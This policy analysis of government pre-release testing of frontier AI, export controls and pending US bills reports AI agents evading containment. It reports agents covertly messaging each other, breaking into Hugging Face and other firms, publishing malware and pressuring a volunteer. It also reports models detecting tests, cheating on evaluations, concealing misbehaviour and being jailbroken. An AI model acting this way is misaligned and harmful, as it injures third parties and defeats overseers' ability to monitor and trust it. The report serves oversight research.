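RAND proposes combining several layers of protection: restricting access to the riskiest tools, screening orders for the materials an attacker would need, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. The United States has recently tightened its rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science headline in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Screening orders has an advantage over testing models because it covers designs from any tool, including untested ones. Screeners still have to recognise unfamiliar sequences as dangerous, so tests of design tools could show what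 screening would miss.

### Publishing results without helping attackers

A detailed report on a biological test could itself help an attacker. The questions would show which problems experts consider important, the scores for each step would show where a model is reliable, and a comparison of safeguards would show which company's model is easiest to misuse. The AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks and does not name the models in its safeguard comparisons. Anthropic left techniques, institutions and countries out of its September report on misuse.

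Publishing a test can also spoil it, even if it contains nothing dangerous. Rodriguez and colleagues published the correct answers to the step they examined, so researchers who repeat the trial with newer models should change the task.

Outsiders still need enough detail to judge whether a test was any good. Hong and colleagues published their methods, numbers and statistical uncertainty after an advisory board that included experts in biosecurity and national security considered the risks and approved publication. Two of the trial's funders, including an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. A government tester could follow the same practice but choose reviewers with no stake in the result.

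When even the testing methods are sensitive, a trusted outsider can read the full report. According to Homeland Security Newswire, SecureBio did this with the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published its conclusions, calling the review the first of its kind. SecureBio knows the subject well, but it could read the report only because Anthropic agreed to share it.

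Without revealing its questions, CAISI could publish the version of the model, the type of test, how long the testers had, how people without the model performed, and the margin of error. The risk of informing attackers justifies withholding parts of a biological assessment, but hardly justifies keeping every assessment secret, as CAISI has had to do since June.

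## How much can a test show?

Testing is better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. If Larkfield's model Heron breaks into a simulated network once, testers know that it can. They learn much less from ten failures, which could be due to weak elicitation or bad luck. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Ten failures in a row

If Heron's true success rate is 26 per cent, its chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. Ten straight failures would be even less likely at any higher rate, so statisticians call 26 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. Ten failures therefore can't rule out a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. A hundred straight failures would lower the bound to about 3 per cent.

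A few successes leave almost as much doubt, hence the wide interval around Claude Mythos Preview's three in ten on the British network range.

Executive Order 14409 allows a review of up to 30 days, or about 21 working days. In that time, a computer can mark thousands of short hacking puzzles. Long attacks take more labour to mark because someone has to read the record of what the model did. The table assumes a specialist spends two hours reviewing each attempt.

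| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Hours of checking | Specialists needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 20 | 1 |
| 100 | 3% | 200 | 2 |
| 300 | 1% | 600 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6,000 | 36 |

These figures cover testing one task in one set-up. Even a success rate of one in 1,000 may be enough for an attacker who can make many attempts. NIST reports that CAISI uses several AI models to search the test records for cheating and other problems, but it still expects people to inspect some records themselves. A 30-day review can catch dangers that appear often but can't rule out rare ones, so a law shouldn't require officials to certify that rare dangers are absent.

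Some dangerous behaviour is very rare. In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. At that average rate of about one run in 23,500, a tester who made 100 runs would have had a 0.4 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour, and would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance.

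But the average is misleading, because all six runs took place in misconfigured test environments. The rate in those environments was presumably much higher, so a small test under the same conditions might have found the problem quickly. The upper bounds in the table likewise apply only to the conditions tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond those conditions.

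### Elicitation that falls short

A test score can miss ability, as an OpenAI hacking evaluation showed in July 2026. The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Yet agents working mostly on those 198 tasks found previously unknown flaws in real systems and broke into Hugging Face. A table of scores would have recorded the unsolved tasks as failures.

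OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of this to agents that used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, and to agents that pooled their work even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Testers who give one agent a few hours alone would measure neither effect. A criminal could deliberately set many agents to work together.

Testers can narrow the gap with more time and help from the developer. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software. Still, no tester can rule out that a better method would have raised the score, so officials need a safety margin. It would be sensible to treat Heron as having crossed a danger threshold if it comes close after a month of testing.

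### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published experiments on training models not to break rules covertly. The training greatly reduced covert rule-breaking, but the models also reasoned more often about whether they were in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models broke rules less often if they recognised a test and more often if they didn't. So some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the test, and might not last in ordinary use.

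Newer models still do this. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of the test environment, cheated, and tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such obvious misconduct, since that suggested it would catch worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and says a conventional test before release can't determine whether it has. Testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to check.

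Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious program would be wrong on the real internet. It then convinced itself that everything around it was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and published the program. An official who saw only the result might conclude that the model was willing to attack strangers. The official would have to read the reasoning to learn that the model also held a false belief, which Anthropic had encouraged by telling it that it had no internet access.

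Testers can rerun a scenario with one detail changed and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic is doing this with its incidents, and is also examining the models' internal workings for signs of what they believed was real. These methods work best on questions about behaviour. A model would have to fail on purpose to hide an ability, and testers can make that harder by training it further on the task.

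### Cheating and unreadable scores

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures reliable.

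Sol had, for example, extracted hidden material that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, although it thinks the wording of the tasks can affect the rate. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models at software and research work. It based that conclusion on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the conclusion did not rest on independent testing alone.

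CAISI responds to cheating by stating the rules clearly, closing loopholes, searching the records and marking violations as failures. This makes comparisons between models fairer. But if Heron fails a hacking test because it broke into the marking software instead of the target, a zero would hide the ability officials most want to know about. Officials should probably record both the score under the rules and how the model broke them.

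OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this was a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private material. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Changes after the test

The risk could change after the review if Larkfield retrains Heron, connects it to a web browser or loosens a filter that irritates customers. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems while attempting ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A business that builds its own product on the model may not have the same protection as people who use ChatGPT.

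Testers therefore need to state the model's version, tools and safeguards with each result, and a significant change in any of them is a reason to test again. Testers can also learn later that the test itself was faulty. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* calls for every evaluation to leave a record, so that a tester who discovers a wrong setting three months later could tell a customer which of its runs the setting affected.

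### The Hugging Face break-in

In May and June 2026, while OpenAI was training research models it did not intend to release, agents found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the staff who led the later security response did not know how much it mattered. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

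On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking evaluations, but by 8 July the agents had got out again. Agents stuck on their tasks began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents.

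Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alert on its network. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores, since many of them already had the answer that OpenAI's marking software required. Some agents refused to take part, but nothing in the set-up stopped the others.

OpenAI had run the evaluations without many of the safeguards on its public products and without its system for monitoring models' reasoning. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors knowing what the agents had done. OpenAI now requires such monitoring in every evaluation that gives tools to a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity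 unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

### One tester, four developers

Irregular, a security company, tests models for several leading developers. One of its test environments was connected to the internet when it should have been closed off. According to SC Media, Irregular later traced its customers' public disclosures to the same fault in a single test scenario. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the company had not configured the isolation controls but had corrected the mistake the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026).

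The most detailed account of the damage is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. The malicious program that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security company. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

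Anthropic thinks the newest model's decision to stop may be a sign of progress, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this incident, too, to a configuration error. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the agents defeated the barrier themselves. OpenAI also reported that its models had reached the internet from one of Irregular's environments.

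Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and in each case stopped before doing more damage. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google notified the authorities. The public learned of the intrusions in September from the Wall Street Journal. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google's reason for not announcing them was that its safety checks had worked. That is a weak reason, because other developers were using the same tester, and an earlier public warning might have led them to check their own runs before late July.

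Containment failed in these cases at a very basic level. Checking before the first run that the environment was really closed could have prevented all of these failures. That check would not have been enough at OpenAI, which had tested its barrier and still missed flaws that the agents found.

### The British institute's 122 runs

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in a hacking evaluation run by a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says these occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

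The institute reported such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of Sol's 35. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online. The usual statistical calculation assumes independence, so it would overstate the certainty of the comparison.

The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and had the developers' misuse filters switched off, because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible by permitted means, though agents sometimes misbehaved in runs without that mistake. The barrier around the institute's own systems held, but no agent tried to break through it.

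General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Monitoring designed for the evaluation might have blocked the first action three days earlier. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access when testing weaker models, and admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

AISI then paused its highest-risk hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned evaluations. The pause had lasted about eight weeks, nearly twice the longest review that Executive Order 14409 allows.

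### What a testing law would have to say about containment

A law requiring more testing would put more models without safeguards into more test environments, including the government's own, so containment rules would have to bind testers and their contractors as well as developers. Developers can currently set conditions for testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to accept a list of practices. If a law compelled Anthropic to hand over a model, the company could no longer refuse a careless tester, so the law would need to set minimum standards.

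The listed precautions are a reasonable start. Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester confirms this before each evaluation. The tester also checks that the task is solvable, states which systems the model may touch, and uses a monitor that ends the run if the model touches any others. Anthropic advises telling a model not to use the internet rather than telling it that it has no access, which may be false.

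Internet access is the hardest point, because a completely sealed test may understate what an attacker could do. Under CAISI's rules, last updated in December 2025, coding tests stay offline, but agents in hacking tests may install software and visit approved sites. OpenAI's agents got out through a service for installing software, so even a small opening needs close monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported in August that laboratories and security firms were reconsidering their methods. A statute could hardly settle this for every kind of test, but it could require a named official to approve each exception in writing and explain why an offline test would not be enough.

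Someone on duty must also have the power to stop a test without asking permission from the people who need the result. If the law sets a deadline for the review, the clock should stop during a safety pause. Otherwise officials would have to choose between continuing a dangerous test and allowing the model to be released unexamined.

The law should require testers to keep complete records and promptly tell the developer, CISA and anyone whose systems a model has entered. If the fault could affect other tests, the other developers need to know too. Congress would also have to decide who pays if a company is compelled to supply a model and it damages a hospital's network during a government test.

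## Can Washington already hold back a model without a testing law?

Washington can already hold back a model without a testing law, at least for a few weeks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering two of its models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to. No testing law required either step. The Commerce Department lifted the controls before any court had ruled on them, so it remains unclear whether it acted lawfully.

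### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict over military use of its model Claude. The Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work unless it agreed within three days. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

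Anthropic did not give in. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Other customers could still use Claude. Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that some observers saw the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June as further punishment.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

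Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

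Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

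Transformer gives CAISI a much smaller role. It reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the suspension, but that the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among people close to Trump. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials may have received CAISI's findings and given them little weight. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened without seeing the assessment.

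### What the tests had shown

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, so that it identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said the jailbreak gave users something that could operate as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor and already known. The company said the government had so far given it only verbal evidence.

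Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but this is the right comparison. The jailbreak showed that a safeguard had failed, but it didn't show that Fable 5 added to the danger from models already on sale.

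The disagreement stems partly from how Anthropic builds its filters, which deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that a dangerous one is less likely to get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and says the Amazon technique only got requests within that margin past the filters. A universal jailbreak would be far more serious. Anthropic said nobody had found one, although the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch.

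Anthropic had let government testers attack the model's safeguards before release, which is most of what a developer would do under a voluntary testing system. The government still restricted the model three days after launch.

### How the suspension ended

On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

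Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgement applied to the old safeguards too, it does little to explain why the government had found them inadequate.

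The government had other reasons to relent besides the new filter. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June also cited promises from the company, including work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

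The same day, Anthropic published a promise to give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to assign staff to work with the testers, provide computing power for their research, and quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks. Some of this continued earlier work with CAISI. But Anthropic made the new promises after it had been unable to sell its best models for more than two weeks, so it is hard to regard them as entirely voluntary.

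### The delay to GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, as the government had requested, and gave officials the partners' names. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the company as calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI also objected to such government approval becoming "the long-term default".

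Published accounts describe a request to OpenAI and do not mention an export-control letter. The company had just seen what such a letter did to its main competitor, so it had good reason to agree. The administration later approved GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both the delay and the approval, so a test result probably did not decide either.

In September the London newspaper City AM reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute did. The request creates no legal duty, but complying could shorten the British tests. If American agencies used a full 30 days and the launch date stayed the same, the British institute might get a model too late for the developer to act on its findings.

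### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that has military uses. The department normally makes rules for a whole class of goods, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

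Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other requires a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

A court would first have to decide whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When a customer in Canada asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. The bill suggests that Congress did not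 think the department already had this power.

The department could answer that access gives away some of the technology, because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rule on giving technology to foreigners inside the United States does not cover compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use a cyber weapon. But that would justify blocking only those answers, whereas Lutnick's letter covered the whole model.

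The order's breadth is another weakness. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter also applied to a nurse in Britain. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick about this and other problems. They requested the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology.

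No judge ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A short suspension is hard to challenge because it may end before a court can hear the case.

Export controls have a stronger legal basis when they cover the weights themselves, because sending weights abroad or giving them to a foreign employee is much closer to an ordinary export. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available, so officials would probably have to act before a developer published an open-weight model. The powers Lutnick cited also do not let officials order a company to submit to a test. Officials can require tests and repairs as a condition of a licence, but a company that could prove it served only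 Americans would not need a licence.

### Other powers

**The Defense Production Act** is better suited to obtaining a model than to holding one back. Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude to the military, and the government could presumably test a model it obtained this way. Anthropic could have argued in court that the Act doesn't let officials rewrite the terms on which a company offers its product. The government can also use the Act to demand information, as Biden did with his reporting requirement, but neither use would keep a model from the public.

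**Emergency economic powers** let a president restrict dealings that involve foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury already uses them to ban some cloud services for Russia, so they cover remote access more clearly than export controls do. But the law protects the free flow of "informational materials", and a developer could argue that a model's answers qualify. An existing emergency order on information technology is also a poor basis, because it is meant to keep risky foreign products out of the United States. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, this route is even weaker than export controls. Emergency powers would also be an awkward way to stop an American company from serving American customers.

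Procurement gives the government control only over what it buys. An agency can refuse to use a model until CAISI has tested it, but the developer can still sell the model to everyone else.

The government has less freedom when it uses procurement to punish a supplier. On 27 August the California court ruled that the measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for its public criticism. The court also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the supply-chain statute, and that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. It pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. The court accepted that the Department of Defense could choose its own AI supplier, so an ordinary testing condition in a contract would be much easier to defend than the blacklist.

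Anthropic has had less success in Washington, where it challenged a second designation that Hegseth made under a different procurement law. The appeals court there refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges seemed sceptical of the company's case at a hearing in May. Judges may therefore defer more to the government when it presents a decision about a supplier as a matter of national security.

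### Is voluntary testing already compulsory?

Some critics think the administration has created compulsory review in practice. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, describes the letter as the mandatory preclearance that Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed ten days earlier. Strictly speaking, the order's "no licensing" clause doesn't restrict powers under other laws. But Kessler gave the critics some support. When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary process.

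Because of that remark, Larkfield's lawyers would probably advise the company to show Heron to the government before release, even though no statute requires it.

The evidence better fits the other view, that these were improvised decisions about individual models. Larkfield could offer Heron for testing, but it would not know which result would keep the model on sale. Lutnick's restrictions applied "until further notice", and the House members had to ask what criteria he would use to lift them and who would decide. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but it had no established way to dispute the evidence before losing its customers. The government also left other models on the market that, according to Anthropic, could do the same things.

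Compulsory testing would cover every model above some threshold, including those nobody had complained about. In June the government acted on one company's report about one model, and the concern was hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might have attracted no attention.

Such decisions may also discourage companies from sharing what they find. Amazon's report led to the suspension of a product made by a company it had invested in, and the next researcher to find a jailbreak may hesitate to tell officials. Developers may become less frank about their own models, too. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

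Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a process set by statute and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for this, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism, days before Lutnick's letter arrived.

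## What would the bills before Congress require?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law requiring tests of frontier AI models. The table compares the four proposals that deal most directly with testing before release. Three come from the current Congress. The fourth, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, lapsed when the previous Congress ended in January 2025. However, it is the only one that would expressly let officials prohibit a release because of the risk they found.

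| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests | Dangers | Time | After a bad result | If the agency is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (introduced November 2026) | Developers of "covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules | NSA | Serious cyber threats; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before release | The developer may release the model |
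| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (introduced 2025) | Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | Loss of control, weaponisation by adversaries and other serious harms | No fixed period | A developer that has cooperated may still release the model | No deadline to miss |
| Secure AI Development Act (text of July 2026) | Providers of models that are, or could be made, very good at tasks posing a serious risk | NSA | Risks to national security, economic security, and public health or safety | Access at least 21 days before release | The NSA offers voluntary guidance | The provider may release the model |
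| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024, lapsed) | Developers of certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer, with a possible Commerce Department review | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks | 90 days | Commerce may prohibit release | The review provisions state no consequence |

The three current proposals will also lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. If they lapse, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

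### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. When Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth", according to his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). He announced his own bill on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. In mid-November it was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

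The Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the NSA, the Department of Defense and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. MeriTalk reports that the developer would also have to hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. This information would help the NSA plan its work. If Larkfield, the invented developer, had already run 5,000 hacking tests on its model Heron, the NSA could check a sample of them and spend its time on subjects Larkfield had neglected.

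The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. That is much broader than the executive order, which covers only hacking. The list conspicuously omits models that evade their developer's control, a danger raised by the summer's break-ins, though the NSA might treat such a model as a cyber threat.

The NSA is also an odd choice to judge a virology experiment. It would need biologists from the Energy Department's laboratories or the National Institutes of Health, and those agencies would have to release them on the NSA's timetable. Some people would rather use private testers, but Gottheimer says outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about clearances, though capacity is a problem for the government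 too.

### Heron's 60 days under the Act

Suppose the Act is law, Commerce has written its rules, and Larkfield wants to release Heron on 1 March. Heron is mediocre at hacking but, without its safeguards, can give a novice real help with growing a dangerous virus. The example assumes that the clock starts once the NSA has both the model and the paperwork, which Commerce's rules would have to settle.

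Larkfield submits Heron on 4 January, day 0. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the NSA as having "full access", which ought to include a version of Heron without refusal training.

The NSA spends the first week connecting Heron to its test systems, checking that those systems are cut off from the internet, and borrowing four biologists. It runs the tests from day 8 to day 20. The hacking results are unremarkable. In biology, the version without safeguards diagnoses most of the failed experiments that the biologists describe to it. On day 17, a red team finds a universal jailbreak that gets the same answers from the public version.

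On day 24 the NSA tells Larkfield what it has found. Larkfield replies that customers can already get similar help from two competing products. The NSA would need a rule for such cases. Heron would look dangerous compared with the internet alone, but it might add little risk compared with models already on sale. Commerce could avoid much of the argument by choosing the comparison in advance.

The initial period ends on 3 February, day 30. If the NSA finishes on time, it might recommend a stronger filter and a rule that only vetted scientists can ask detailed laboratory questions. Larkfield would have to make both changes before release. If the changes took three weeks, the company would be ready on 24 February and could still launch on 1 March. The review would not have reduced its sales, because it submitted Heron eight weeks before the planned launch.

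Someone would have to decide whether Larkfield had really carried out the recommendations, since a new filter might miss a slightly altered jailbreak. If Larkfield retrained Heron itself, that might count as a substantial modification, and the NSA could start a new review of the change it had asked for. The rules could avoid this by allowing a short retest of repairs instead.

The NSA could instead extend the review on day 30. The new deadline would be 5 March, day 60, so Larkfield would miss its launch date even if the NSA found nothing more. If the recommendations arrived on the last day and the repairs took three weeks, Heron would be ready on 26 March.

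If the NSA had still not completed the review by the end of 5 March, the Act would allow Larkfield to release Heron the next day without fixing the jailbreak. Larkfield would know about the problem, and a careful company would fix it anyway.

This default protects developers from an agency that takes six months to act. It also gives a developer a reason to answer the NSA's questions slowly, so the rules should suspend the deadline while the agency waits for information. They should also suspend it during a safety pause, since a pause as long as the British institute's eight weeks would use up 56 of the maximum 60 days.

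The extension would make the agency's staffing problem worse if officials used it routinely. If the agency reviewed 20 models a year, extending each review from 30 to 60 days would double the average number under review to 3.3. That number would rise further because the Act also covers substantial modifications, and developers modify their models often.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

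Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced their bill in the Senate in 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program". Developers of the largest systems would have to take part and provide material the department asked for, including detailed information about a system's training and architecture.

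No one could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. A developer that deployed one anyway would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The duties only require the developer to cooperate. If Larkfield took part in the programme and supplied everything the department requested, it would have complied, even if the report on Heron's help with viruses was terrible. It could then release Heron, and the department could not use this provision to stop it.

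The bill also has no equivalent of the 30-day limit in Gottheimer's bill. Larkfield could argue that it was complying from the day it handed over the material, so it could launch before the tests were finished. The department could answer that a developer has not taken part until the tests are finished, in which case a staff shortage could hold up a model indefinitely. A court would probably have to decide unless Congress added a deadline.

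The Energy Department has some advantages as a tester. Its laboratories employ weapons experts who already hold clearances, and it has tested models for nuclear risks. The bill also covers loss of control, which fits this year's incidents better than a list of weapons does. But the department would want the NSA's help on hacking, so this bill would create the same need to borrow specialists as Gottheimer's, in the other direction.

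### Does Warner's bill compel testing?

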